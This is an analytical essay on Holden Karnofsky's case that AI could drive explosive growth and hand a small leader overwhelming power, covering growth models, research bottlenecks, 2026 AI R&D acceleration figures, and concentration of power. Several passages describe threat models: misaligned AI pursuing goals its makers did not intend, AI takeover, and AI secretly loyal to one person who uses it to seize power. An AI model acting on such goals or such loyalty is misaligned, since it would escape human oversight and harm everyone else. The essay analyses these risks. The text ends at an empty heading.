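# Holden Karnofsky on AI, explosive growth and dangerous power imbalances

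## What does Karnofsky claim, and how could AI make growth explode?

Holden Karnofsky is a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell and of Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation now called Coefficient Giving. In 2025 he joined Anthropic, the maker of the Claude AI models, where he works on safety policy, according to Clearer Thinking's *The most important century* (2025). He has a large financial stake in the company, which his wife co-founded, and he took questions about it in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* (2025).

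Karnofsky's "Most Important Century" series, published on his blog Cold Takes in 2021 and 2022, argues that this century could be the most important in human history, because people may build AI that makes science, technology and the economy advance at explosive speed. His 2023 post "Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment): an overview" adds the worry that a country or coalition that leads on such AI could become far more powerful than everyone else. A small lead is only that dangerous if technology is advancing very fast, so this worry depends largely on the claim about growth.

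Karnofsky uses *transformative AI* to mean AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future, as the Industrial Revolution did. *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021) focuses on one kind, which he calls PASTA, for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement". PASTA is AI that can do essentially all the human work that goes into speeding up science and technology. It could be one system or a collection of them, and it need not match people at everything else. It might quickly invent *digital people*, hypothetical computer simulations of people that could be copied, sped up and reset. It might also turn out to be *misaligned AI*, which pursues aims its makers did not intend. In one of his examples, a system gets rewarding feedback whenever it gains control of more electric power, and ends up pursuing electric power as a goal.

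In *AI Timelines* (2021), Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. A survey of AI researchers gave roughly 20%, 50% and 70% for the same years. An estimate that deliberately used little more than how long people had been trying to build such AI and how much they had invested gave 8%, 13% and 20%. Karnofsky disclosed that many of the reports he drew on came from Open Philanthropy while he was its co-chief executive. An outside review, *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, found his numbers reasonable in light of those reports, but it mostly checked his reading of them.

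It is unclear whether he would still give those dates. In 2025 he told 80,000 Hours that if AI comes to match human researchers at AI research, he sees a 50% chance that the following six to twelve months will bring at least as much progress as several earlier years did.

None of Karnofsky's dates has arrived yet, but many forecasters have moved towards earlier ones. In a tournament that closed in October 2022, superforecasters (people with strong records at predicting world events) gave advanced AI a 50% chance by 2060, the same as Karnofsky, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*. By 2026, Redwood Research put the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30%, about double its earlier figure (*AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*). In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, one forecaster's median date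 for AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* cites a later forecast from Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, whose median for the full automation of remote work was 2045. In "AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it" (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored eighteen months of AI forecasts and concluded that almost everyone had expected too little progress, superforecasters and the public most of all. Those were recent, short-range predictions, not dates like 2060, but if Karnofsky's 2021 numbers are wrong, they now look more likely to be too late than too early.

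### The Duplicator

In *The Duplicator* (2021), Karnofsky explains the mechanism without AI, using a machine from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* that turns one person into two identical people. The copy is an adult with the original's skills and state of mind, and each copy costs something to make. A world with such a machine would no longer be short of its scarcest workers. Copies of Jennifer Doudna, the biologist who co-invented the gene-editing method CRISPR, could run the experiments she has no time for, and other copies could take up physics or computer science.

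That would be a large gain, but it would happen only once. Explosive growth comes from a feedback loop. An economy's output depends on how many people work, how much equipment they have, and how productively they use it. People also have the ideas that raise productivity. Those ideas raise output, the extra output feeds more children, and the larger population then has ideas faster. *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, Tom Davidson's 2021 study for Open Philanthropy, illustrates this with invented numbers, in which every 100 new ideas let the population double. A small ancient population might take 3,000 years to have 100 ideas, a later, larger one 1,000 years, and a still larger one 300.

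Then, in the richer countries, the loop broke. From about 1880, by Davidson's dating, families there had fewer children even as they grew wealthier. Demographers call this change the demographic transition. Ideas still raised output, but the output now made people richer instead of more numerous, and the number of heads having ideas stopped responding to it. Income per person in the leading economies has grown at a fairly constant rate since 1900, which is what one would expect if the loop had been doing the accelerating. (Plenty else changed in those decades, so the timing is suggestive and no more.)

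Raising a child takes years of the parents' attention, and money does little to make the child grow up faster. But anyone who owns a computer program that can do a researcher's job can run another copy as soon as there is a computer to run it on. Ideas would then lead to better chips, more efficient programs and more money for computers, which would allow more AI workers, who would produce more ideas. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) also argue in *Explosive growth from AI automation* that AI could revive the increasing returns that once made growth accelerate. Erdil takes the explosion seriously but does not expect it soon, giving a date of 2045.

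Karnofsky argued in 2021 that ordinary computers had not already caused explosive growth because they could not carry out every step of having new ideas and getting themselves copied more cheaply. The slow growth of the human population therefore still limited economic growth. Davidson illustrates this with laptops. Giving the world's workers a billion excellent laptops would raise output, but once there were 10 billion, another billion would hardly matter because nobody would be free to use them. If AI could use the extra laptops, the number of human workers would no longer be the limit.

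### The loop as an equation

Let A be the level of technology and N the population. Assume that N is proportional to A, as in a farming society where better techniques feed more mouths and nobody gets richer. Assume also that the growth rate of A is proportional to N, because twice as many people have twice as many ideas. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A itself, which gives

dA/dt = kA²

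where k is a constant. Under ordinary exponential growth the right-hand side would be kA. The solution is A(t) = A₀/(1 − kA₀t), with A₀ the starting level, and it reaches infinity when t = 1/(kA₀). Suppose growth starts at 1% a year. Technology doubles after 50 years, again after another 25, again after another 12.5, and it gets through infinitely many doublings before year 100.

Ideas may get harder to find as the easy ones run out. We can model this by multiplying the growth rate by A^(−b), where a larger b means that ideas get harder to find more quickly as A rises. The equation becomes dA/dt = kA^(2−b), and the growth rate is kA^(1−b). As long as b is below 1, the growth rate still rises with A, and A still reaches infinity in finite time. At b = 1 growth is steady and exponential, and above 1 it slows down.

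After the demographic transition, N no longer rises with A. If N stays fixed, the growth rate is constant when b is zero and falls when b is positive. If N instead grows at a steady rate n, independently of A, technology settles into steady growth at n/b. The last eighty years resemble this second case. In the full version of Davidson's report, Open Philanthropy notes that the number of researchers has grown exponentially while income per head has grown only at a constant rate. The steady growth of the twentieth century is therefore no evidence against the loop, though it is decent evidence that ideas get harder to find.

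Karnofsky accepts that ideas get harder to find. In 2025 he told 80,000 Hours that innovation rises with the number of researchers and falls with how much they have already discovered. He expects AI to add enough researchers to outweigh the second effect. This is a guess about which effect is larger, and nobody has measured b for a world in which AI does the research.

Textbook growth models do not explode like this because of an assumption about technology. David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), another Open Philanthropy study, explains that in Robert Solow's standard model, technology improves at a fixed rate for reasons outside the model. If output funds research instead, the system becomes unstable. Roodman illustrates this with an imaginary economy that has one unit each of labour, equipment, skills and technology and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, reinvestment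 doubles all four inputs. Doubling labour, equipment and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output quadruples. The next generation has four times as much to reinvest, which adds four units to each input and triples it from two to six. Output then rises ninefold, to 36.

### An example with copies

In a footnote to *The Duplicator*, Karnofsky gives the example of an economy in which 100 people make 100 units of output. Every 10 units are enough to make one more copy of a worker. The 100 people's ideas also raise productivity by 5%, and he uses 5% again for the second year. In the table below, ideas are instead assumed to scale with population, as the loop requires, so 110 people raise productivity by 5.5%.

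| Year | Workers | Output per worker | Total output | Growth | Total output with 100 workers throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.000 | 100 | | 100 |
| 2 | 110 | 1.050 | 115.5 | 15.5% | 105 |
| 3 | 121.6 | 1.108 | 134.6 | 16.6% | 110.3 |
| 4 | 135.0 | 1.175 | 158.7 | 17.8% | 115.8 |

Growth stays at 5% forever if the population is fixed, but with copies the growth rate rises, slowly at first. By the same rule, output passes 600 in year 10 and 15,000 in year 16, by which time it is more than doubling each year. Karnofsky's spreadsheet soon reached numbers too large for the software to handle, whereas a version with exponential population growth ran for about 1,000 simulated years without trouble.

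Growth accelerates in the example even if ideas don't scale with population. If productivity grows at a steady 5%, output runs 100, 115.5, 134.0, 156.2, and its growth rate still creeps up because a more productive worker pays for more copies. In this respect the example is more explosive than the equation, where technology sets a ceiling on population. In the example, output keeps buying copies every year, so the workforce grows faster whenever productivity rises, however hard new ideas are to find. But the example leaves out land, energy and machinery. It assumes that nothing gets scarce as the workers multiply and that each copy is as useful as the last, and a sceptic should question those assumptions.

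Karnofsky concludes that an economy that has lately taken a few decades to double could, with a Duplicator, double every year or even every month. He gives no calculation for those specific speeds, and they are well beyond the explosive growth Davidson set out to assess, which he defines as 30% a year, or a doubling every two to three years. Even that would be strange to live through. At ten times today's pace, the electrification of Britain and the United States, which took from 1880 to 1950, would have taken seven years. Doubling every month would multiply output by about 4,000 in one year.

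### How long can growth go on?

Physical limits would stop any such process well short of infinity. Karnofsky's *This Can't Go On* (2021) points out that they would also stop ordinary growth. At 2% a year, the economy doubles about every 35 years, and after 8,200 years it would be 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size. Our galaxy probably has fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, and nobody could get beyond it in that time, so each atom would have to support several economies as big as today's. Some readers objected that people could keep getting better off without using more material, and he replied in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*. Faster growth would reach these limits sooner. By his arithmetic, doubling every year could last at most about 250 years, and doubling every month at most 20 years.

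Karnofsky argues that steady growth of a few percent is a poor default assumption. On a logarithmic scale, where each step up is a multiplication, the world economy since 1950 looks like a straight line that one could extend with a ruler. When the chart starts in 5000 BC, the last two centuries are nearly vertical. He sees a similar pattern in science. Isaac Asimov's chronology of discoveries starts 4 million years BC, but 553 of its 654 pages deal with the years after 1500, though Karnofsky grants that such books may favour the recent past. From here, growth could fade into stagnation, accelerate into an explosion, or end in a collapse.

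The arithmetic about atoms seems sound, but we can infer little from it about this century. Growth could continue at 2% for a very long time before atoms ran short, and it could just as well end by slowing down. Karnofsky needs the feedback loop to explain why growth might speed up instead, and some reason to think the loop has worked before.

### Does history fit the loop?

Roodman tried to measure this. He took estimates of the world's total output from 10,000 BCE ($1.6 billion, or 4 million people living on $400 a year each) to 2019 (about $74 trillion). He then fitted a model in which growth can rise with the size of the economy and is also subject to random shocks. In the model's median projection from 2019, output reaches infinity in 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way.

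Roodman does not believe that output will actually become infinite. Inventions take time to spread, and any delay makes the projected economy enormous rather than infinite. When he added natural resources that growth uses up, the simulated economy grew rapidly and then crashed. The 16-year range also leaves out the possibility that the model has the wrong shape, and there are signs that it does. When fitted only to the data before each date, it predicts too little output in 1820, 1870 and 1913, and too much since 1990.

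An earlier forecast of the same kind has already failed. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and jokingly predicted that it would reach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by the time Roodman wrote. The curve had fitted two thousand years of data, but it stopped fitting because people changed how many children they had.

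In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel examined the data to see whether growth had tended to rise in proportion to the size of the economy from the beginnings of farming to the twentieth century, as the economist Michael Kremer had argued in 1993. He found "very little empirical support" for it. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BC come from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Growth clearly sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but a one-off jump explains that at least as well as a long acceleration does, and is much weaker grounds for expecting growth to speed up again.

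Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied in a comment on Garfinkel's post. He agreed that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are probably too noisy to use, but argued that dropping them removes one piece of evidence for continuous acceleration and one of the main pieces of evidence against it. After 1500, where the data are best, a series of separate steady phases fits badly and needs more adjustable parameters to fit at all. Garfinkel was also testing strict proportionality, the case b = 0 in the equation above. Any b below 1 eventually leads to an explosion, and data this poor can hardly confirm or rule out the milder cases.

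A little evidence comes from outside the disputed series. Davidson reports that Kremer compared five regions that had been cut off from one another, and their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BC. By luck alone, that would happen once in 120 times. The match supports the claim that more people produce more ideas, though five regions is a tiny sample.

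Before his main posts on growth came out, Karnofsky addressed doubts about long-run acceleration in *A note on historical economic growth* (Cold Takes, July 2021). He writes that acceleration fits the historical record reasonably but ambiguously, and that he is far from confident in it. If it turned out to be wrong, he would rely on the economist Robin Hanson's account from 2000, which describes history as a series of distinct growth modes (foraging, farming and industry), each much faster than the one before. Hanson estimated that a new mode, if it resembled the earlier ones, could arrive within a century and double the economy every two weeks or less. Karnofsky says explosive growth this century is plausible on either account, and that his case is only somewhat weaker without long-run acceleration.

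That seems fair, but Hanson is extrapolating from two transitions, and Karnofsky himself sees no very strong reason why growth modes should follow a pattern. Davidson adds that many economists explain the Industrial Revolution by a one-time change, such as a move to production methods that need less land, which gives less reason to think AI would speed growth up again. History therefore doesn't rule out explosive growth, but the case for it rests mostly on theory. Standard growth models often produce an explosion when they include AI that can replace human workers. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* describes the reports by Davidson and by Erdil and Besiroglu as useful thought experiments with limited methods.

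In 2021 Davidson put at least 10% on AI-driven explosive growth this century, and at least 25% on growth slowing until the world economy doubled only about every 50 years. The 10% roughly multiplies a more than 30% chance that human-level AI arrives in time by a more than one in three chance that growth explodes if it does. Recent forecasts would raise the first estimate considerably, but the second much less. The second depends partly on whether some essential task still needs people, because one such task could hold all the others to a human pace.

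## Could a lead of a few months be worth centuries of progress?

Karnofsky's worry about power imbalances depends on how quickly AI could advance technology. His 2023 overview, *Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)*, suggests that AI could perhaps produce "hundreds of years of scientific and technological advancement" in a few months or less. A developer that reached this point a few months before its rivals would then have technology effectively hundreds of years ahead of theirs. Karnofsky offers this as one way of thinking about the problem and gives no calculation.

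A lead is worth its length multiplied by how much faster than usual the leader is progressing. Three hundred years is 1,200 quarters, so a three-month lead is worth 300 years of progress at the usual rate only if AI makes progress 1,200 times faster. Even one century would take progress 400 times faster. If progress is 10 times faster, three months are worth two and a half years, and if it is twice as fast, they are worth six months.

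Karnofsky acknowledges that his concern depends heavily on how fast AI advances. In the interview *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), he said he wouldn't be that worried if AI spent a decade slightly below human ability, another decade level with it and a third slightly above. But he expected the step from near-human AI to AI that advances science very fast to take months or years, with the biggest jumps in the fields with the fewest bottlenecks.

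### The last one per cent

In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Karnofsky says the objection he finds most serious is that AI able to do 99% of what science needs might have far less effect than AI able to do all of it. It might propose experiments without being able to run them, or run them and then wait for a regulator's permission. People might not trust it with jobs it could do well. Even an AI that could do everything a scientist does would have to wait for experiments to finish. He thinks the objection is about right. It also weakens the expert forecasts he relies on, because the experts may have been imagining AI that was almost as capable as PASTA but had far less effect.

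A formula that computer engineers call Amdahl's law shows how much the last 1% can matter. Let p be the share of research time that AI speeds up, and s the factor by which it does so. The rest takes as long as before, so

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If p is 99%, the overall speed-up can never exceed 100, however large s becomes.

| Overall speed-up | Worth of a three-month lead | Most research time that can stay at human pace |
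|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 6 months | 50% |
| 10-fold | 2.5 years | 10% |
| 100-fold | 25 years | 1% |
| 1,200-fold | 300 years | 0.08% |

In the bottom row, three centuries of research can include at most three months of waiting that AI cannot shorten, which is less time than a single large drug trial takes. The formula is too strict in one respect, because it assumes that the slow steps stay the same and happen one after another. Researchers who had unlimited time to think but whose experiments were slow would run fewer experiments, choose them better and run many at the same time.

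Karnofsky replies that AI doesn't need to automate the whole economy, or even all of science. It might be enough for AI to keep improving computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and space probes that could build more computers where energy and metal are plentiful. Progress in each of these industries could speed up the others, making energy, materials and computing power grow explosively. Misaligned AI could then get hold of dangerous amounts of materials and energy. Creating digital people would take a further advance, such as a way for AI to do neuroscience by simulation.

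This makes the list of things to automate much shorter, but most of what remains is heavy industry. Somebody has to dig mines, build factories and work out why early robots break down. Karnofsky admits that he has not spelled out how AI could do each step quickly, or shown convincingly that progress would escape the bottlenecks. He expects closer study to support him, partly because the list is short and partly because of his impressions of who in the debate is well informed, which are hard for an outsider to check.

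### How well can fast work replace slow work?

Economists discuss the same problem in terms of the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. When it is below 1, no amount of the plentiful input fully replaces the scarce one. If human work has a weight of 1% in the standard formula and AI does unlimited amounts of everything else, output can rise only about 3-fold with an elasticity of 0.2, 100-fold with 0.5 (which reproduces Amdahl's law), and 100 million-fold with 0.8. So the answer depends heavily on the elasticity, which nobody has measured for research done mostly by AI. *GATE* (2025), a growth model built to study AI automation, uses a single fixed elasticity, although the real value probably varies by task and changes over time. It also leaves out laws that could reserve some jobs, such as being a judge, for people.

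The economist Charles Jones has done much of the recent sceptical work. According to the literature review in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), he and Christopher Tonetti built a model in 2026 in which AI can automate the production of both goods and ideas, but growth is still held back by tasks that improve slowly, which Jones calls "weak links". In a model by Davidson and colleagues (2026), growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads through the remaining tasks fast enough. These results are compatible. Under Amdahl's law, the maximum speedup rises from 100-fold to 1,000-fold if the share of work left to people shrinks from 1% to 0.1%, so the effect on growth depends on how long each bottleneck lasts.

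Some weak links may last because people want them to. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that verification is the final weak link, because even if AI does 99% of the work, people still have to check that it did what they wanted, and the checking limits how fast the work can go. A developer in a race could move faster by skipping the checks, but it would know less about what it was building.

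Physical work is another candidate. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) treats some physical tasks as essential and examines when people would go on doing them. If computing power is limited, they would do so as long as automating those tasks takes a very large amount of it. If computing power is unlimited, people would go on doing physical tasks only if at least one essential task were impossible to automate, which is a much stronger assumption. Physical work is therefore a better reason to expect a delay than a permanent limit, but a delay is enough to support scepticism about what a lead of a few months could achieve.

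### The number of AI workers

Sheer numbers of AIs might also make progress very fast. Karnofsky told Wiblin and Harris that one can make the whole case for concern about AI while assuming that it never becomes smarter than the most capable humans, because there could be so many copies. By his rough figures, researchers had cut the computing needed for a given level of AI performance 15- to 18-fold over perhaps a decade, mostly by sitting at computers, thinking of ideas and trying them. If AI did that work and made itself twice as efficient, the same chips would run twice as many AIs. The larger workforce might then double efficiency again, creating the same feedback loop as the Duplicator without the need to build more machines.

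Whether progress accelerates depends on the returns to research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the condition that each doubling of total research effort to date must at least double efficiency. Suppose the number of chips stays fixed and the first doubling of effort takes a year. If each doubling of effort brings one and a half doublings of efficiency, the second doubling of effort takes eight and a half months and the third takes six. If it brings only half a doubling of efficiency, the second takes 17 months and the third takes two years. The AIs must also become able to do more kinds of task, because otherwise the people doing the remaining tasks will limit everything else, however many copies of the AIs are running.

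In 2025, 80,000 Hours summarised Karnofsky as thinking that human-level AI might do "millions of person-years" of work within months. He meant this partly as a reason for hope, since the AIs could spend the time making AI safe. A million AIs working at human speed would do 250,000 person-years of work in three months, so reaching millions would take more copies or faster ones. In a field with 10,000 researchers, a million person-years is a century of labour. It would probably produce much less than a century of progress, because the copies would all work at once and could not build on results nobody had yet.

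In the same interview, he explains why he watches AI research more closely than any other use of AI. He thinks humans run the world because they invent things, so AI that could do research as well as people could change who holds power. He sees research on AI itself as the most likely early warning, because companies already try every day to get AI to do it well, and he knew of nobody making a comparable effort with robotics. Progress there could also be dangerous on its own, because AI that was good only at AI research might improve so quickly that every other risk arrived before anyone could react.

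Karnofsky imagines an AI company with a few hundred researchers that suddenly hires a million fast-working clones of its best few dozen. He thinks the clones must make some difference, contrary to the view that little would happen because the company has no additional chips for testing ideas and training models. AI companies pay enormous sums for individual researchers, which would make no sense if talent added nothing. A company with too many researchers and too few chips would also reorganise and look for improvements that need little computing. He grants that chips might still become the limit after some amount of progress.

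A formula gives some idea of the sizes involved. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

If a company goes from 500 researchers to a million with the same chips, labour rises 2,000-fold and progress speeds up about 65-fold. A three-month lead would then be worth about 16 years of progress in AI software. A 1,200-fold speedup from added labour alone would take about 400,000 times as much labour. The formula is unreliable that far from the conditions it was made for, and it ignores that new ideas get harder to find. Still, it suggests that the million clones could speed up progress a great deal without making a three-month lead worth centuries.

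Karnofsky's 2025 forecast is also more modest. He gave an even chance of several years' worth of AI progress happening within six to twelve months. If "several" means three to five, that is a 3-fold to 10-fold acceleration. Centuries of progress would have to come afterwards, from applying the improved AI to the rest of science.

Karnofsky addresses the objection that the world has added a great many researchers over the last 50 years without progress speeding up. He expects AI to add far more. To illustrate how discovery gets harder, he notes that Galileo could learn basic physics by rolling balls down slopes, while physicists today need giant colliders. This example slightly weakens his case, because a collider takes years to build, and a million extra theorists could not get one running within a few months.

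### Measurements from 2026

The best evidence about AI research comes from Anthropic, Karnofsky's employer. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR, an independent evaluator, spent 11 weeks on the study and interviewed about 15 employees. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The main public measure is an index of test scores, mostly on tasks with clear answers. The speed-up ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how the tests are analysed, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4-fold.

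Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore cannot check the analysis that bears most directly on the weak point in Karnofsky's argument.

A doubled pace of AI progress implies that the researchers themselves have sped up much more, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (She works at METR but had no part in the study and did not see the redacted material.) Progress comes from larger training runs as well as better software, so software has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for the overall pace to double. Improving software in turn takes both researchers and computing power to test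 their ideas. If these two inputs matter equally, researchers must work four to nine times as fast. After allowing for ideas getting harder to find, she estimates a speedup of roughly 10-fold, close to the 12-fold that Anthropic staff informally report.

If Cotra is right, people think and write code ten times faster, but a bottleneck means the whole process goes only twice as fast. A three-month lead would then be worth six months of progress at the old pace. But Cotra stresses that the gains could compound, and writes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

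Critics question how much of the doubling AI has caused. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers speed up has a strong incentive to buy them more computing power for experiments, and that accounting for that extra computing power brings AI's share below half. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, notes that OpenAI's models had a similar doubling in 2024, when the company began training them at scale to reason through problems, but Anthropic's models did not. Anthropic may have got the same one-off gain later. That explanation fits the public scores well, though it cannot account for evidence that only METR has seen.

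OpenAI's figures look more dramatic. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examined 13 of the company's models and found loss falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that it covers only the first stage of training, not the later stage in which models learn to solve problems. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly equal loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability, so the faster fall in loss does not mean that capability is rising seven times faster. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up the first stage for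 two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once.

These figures all concern AI research, and faster progress there doesn't by itself speed up science as a whole. Lorica finds it unclear how well METR's results apply even to more complex real-world work. Other fields probably differ greatly in how much they could gain. Mathematics is close to the ideal case for Karnofsky, with almost nothing in the last 1%, because a proof needs no laboratory or regulatory approval and a computer can check it. Medicine is near the other extreme, because faster AI could shorten the search for a new drug, but patients in a trial would still take just as long to respond to it.

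## Would the leader dominate everyone else, and for how long?

Karnofsky's 2023 overview on Cold Takes has only a few paragraphs on power imbalances. He suggests that whoever leads on AI might be like the "few smallish European states" that once took over much of the world. He is concerned here more with countries and coalitions than with individual companies.

The comparison suits his main point, that better technology can make up for small numbers. In 2025 he told 80,000 Hours that the outcome of a long conflict depends on who starts with more resources, who is defending and who has the better technology. A tiny force with guns can attack a large one without them and win. But the European conquests took centuries, and in the Americas they depended heavily on disease and local allies. Several rival states shared the gains. Despite their large technological lead, none of them gained control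 of the world, and nearly all of their empires have since broken up.

Karnofsky considers the worry about power imbalances "generally overrated compared to misaligned AI" but "still very important". If misaligned AI defeats humanity, it hardly matters which country built it. He also worries that powerful AI could spread too widely before anyone has assessed the risks. His example comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who imagines home biology tools that would let anyone with basic training kill millions. The two worries conflict, because the easy copying that stops one country from gaining a dominant lead in AI also makes AI available to people who might use it that way.

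### Why accelerating growth favours the leader

Karnofsky doesn't model how a small lead becomes a large one, but the growth equation from earlier can illustrate it. Suppose technology in each of two countries follows dA/dt = A², neither learns from the other, and the leader starts 10% ahead.

| Time | Leader | Follower | Leader ÷ follower | The same ratio under equal exponential growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
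| 0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 0.8 | 9.2 | 5.0 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 0.9 | 110 | 10 | 11 | 1.1 |

The follower stays about 0.09 time units behind the leader throughout, or about 11 months if one unit is ten years. The gap in technology widens because the leader gets much more done in 11 months at the end than at the beginning.

This depends on growth accelerating. If ideas get harder to find so quickly that growth is only exponential, the leader stays 10% ahead. If they get harder to find even faster, the follower gradually catches up. If physical limits cap technology at 100, the leader reaches the cap just before time 0.9 and the follower draws level 11 months later. The leader would therefore have to use those months to do something lasting, such as disarming its rival or taking resources the rival could not get back.

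### Can a leader keep its technology to itself?

Real followers learn from leaders. If the follower in the example can copy whatever the leader had six months earlier, it reaches 17 at time 0.9 instead of 10, still far behind the leader's 110. If copying takes only five weeks, the follower reaches about 54. So copying can limit a lead, but it has to be quicker when the leader is growing faster.

One quick method is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A follower can do this without seeing how the leader built its model.

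In late 2026 several companies are close together at the front, and the best models that anyone can download, which are Chinese, are only months behind. Karnofsky expected something like this, telling the Dwarkesh Podcast that several developers would probably be "all hot on each other's heels".

That is only mildly reassuring, since the two countries in the table are also close for most of the time. A company can also stop outsiders from distilling its best model by not releasing it, and the leading companies already have stronger models than the ones they sell. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* adds that leaks and spying would fall sharply once AIs had replaced the people who know the secrets. The commenter thinks that even a small nation could then outgrow everyone else with a head start of years, or maybe months, as long as the others did not attack it or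 cut off its trade.

The piece under discussion, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), is by Tom Davidson, who wrote the 2021 growth report and now works at the research organisation Forethought. Davidson asks whether a country could gain what Bostrom calls a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination, through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone or breaking international norms. He considers trade, the spread of technology and the resources of space, and describes ways that one nation could come to control more than 99% of world output (Davidson 2025, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?*, abstract). His conclusions are tentative, and he leaves aside whether other countries would use force to stop the leader.

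Suppose a country starts with a quarter of world output while the rest of the world keeps growing at 3% a year. If the country grew at 10% a year, it would take about 87 years to reach 99% of world output. At 30% it would take about 24 years, and if its output doubled every year, a little under nine. Throughout that time, other countries would have to go without the technology behind the leader's growth, even while trading with it. Outgrowing the world therefore takes a much longer lead than the few months in Karnofsky's example, unless growth is faster still. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) offers a framework for distinguishing self-reinforcing leads from temporary ones, and I think the natural place to start is how long other countries would go without the technology.

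Karnofsky uses the term *Adversarial Technological Maturity* for a world in which rival coalitions that already have very advanced technology race or fight for influence. In Cold Takes' *How to make the best of the most important century?*, he explains that each coalition might fear that another was about to set up a permanent regime, and might attack early to prevent it. The outcome of such a war would be hard to predict because AI might keep producing new weapons. He ranks this scenario second only to misaligned AI among the bad ways the transition could go, though he thinks some versions could be worse than misaligned AI, for instance if power went to people who deliberately inflict suffering. The outcome of the earlier race to develop AI does not settle whether such a conflict happens, because a coalition that developed it long before anyone else might use its lead to prevent a conflict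 or might start one.

### Seizing power from within

By 2025 Karnofsky was also discussing the risk that an individual could take over the world. He told 80,000 Hours that this is probably less likely than an AI takeover, but that the two risks are "in the ballpark of each other" in importance. He said a human takeover might even be worse, because people can be vindictive and some enjoy the suffering of others. He thought his community had focused a little too much on misaligned AI, though he still ranked misalignment first. In 2023 he had called the worry about power overrated, but he was mostly warning against the urge to help a favoured side win.

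Karnofsky describes two ways one person could come to dominate everyone else. In one, a head of state hands the military over to AI faster and more recklessly than other countries do, and uses the advantage to conquer them. In the other, AI comes to run much of the economy and the armed forces but is secretly loyal to one person, who may work at an AI company or have hacked into one. That person would command AIs that amount to something like a whole population without a conscience.

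Rulers today need other people's cooperation. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson gives the example of a military coup in Ghana, after which dissatisfaction spread so widely that the soldiers handed power back to a more democratic government. Soldiers have families and neighbours, and they find it hard to go on ruling a country that does not want them. Anthropic similarly argues that repression has always needed human enforcers and might no longer need them. It concludes that China's Communist Party leading on AI is among the greatest threats to a successful transition. The point about enforcers seems right to me, but it applies to any government, and an American AI company has an obvious interest in the conclusion about China.

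A leader might take over without a coup. *The easiest pathway to control is through executive power* argues that military coups are rare in wealthy democracies, and that leaders such as Putin and Orbán hollowed out working electoral systems by quasi-legal means. A leader who did this would be well placed to command AI-run forces as they arrived. Most officials would not have to help, as long as they were too afraid to resist. Rose Hadshar, also at Forethought, describes a slower process in which AI would do all the valuable work, people would lose the leverage that their labour gives them, and governments might stop caring what they want.

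Karnofsky suggests that an AI company could require someone else to check the plan and the data before anyone, including its chief executive, trains a model. The company could also train its AI to refuse to help with a power grab. He is wary of having AI report its users, because false alarms could be disastrous. But anyone planning a large crime today has to recruit people who might talk, and he is not sure we should give up that safeguard. Freely available models might also help, since a would-be dictator's opponents would have the same AI, though a head of state would still have an army. He says he has no plan that would bring the risk below 1%.

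### Could a regime last for billions of years?

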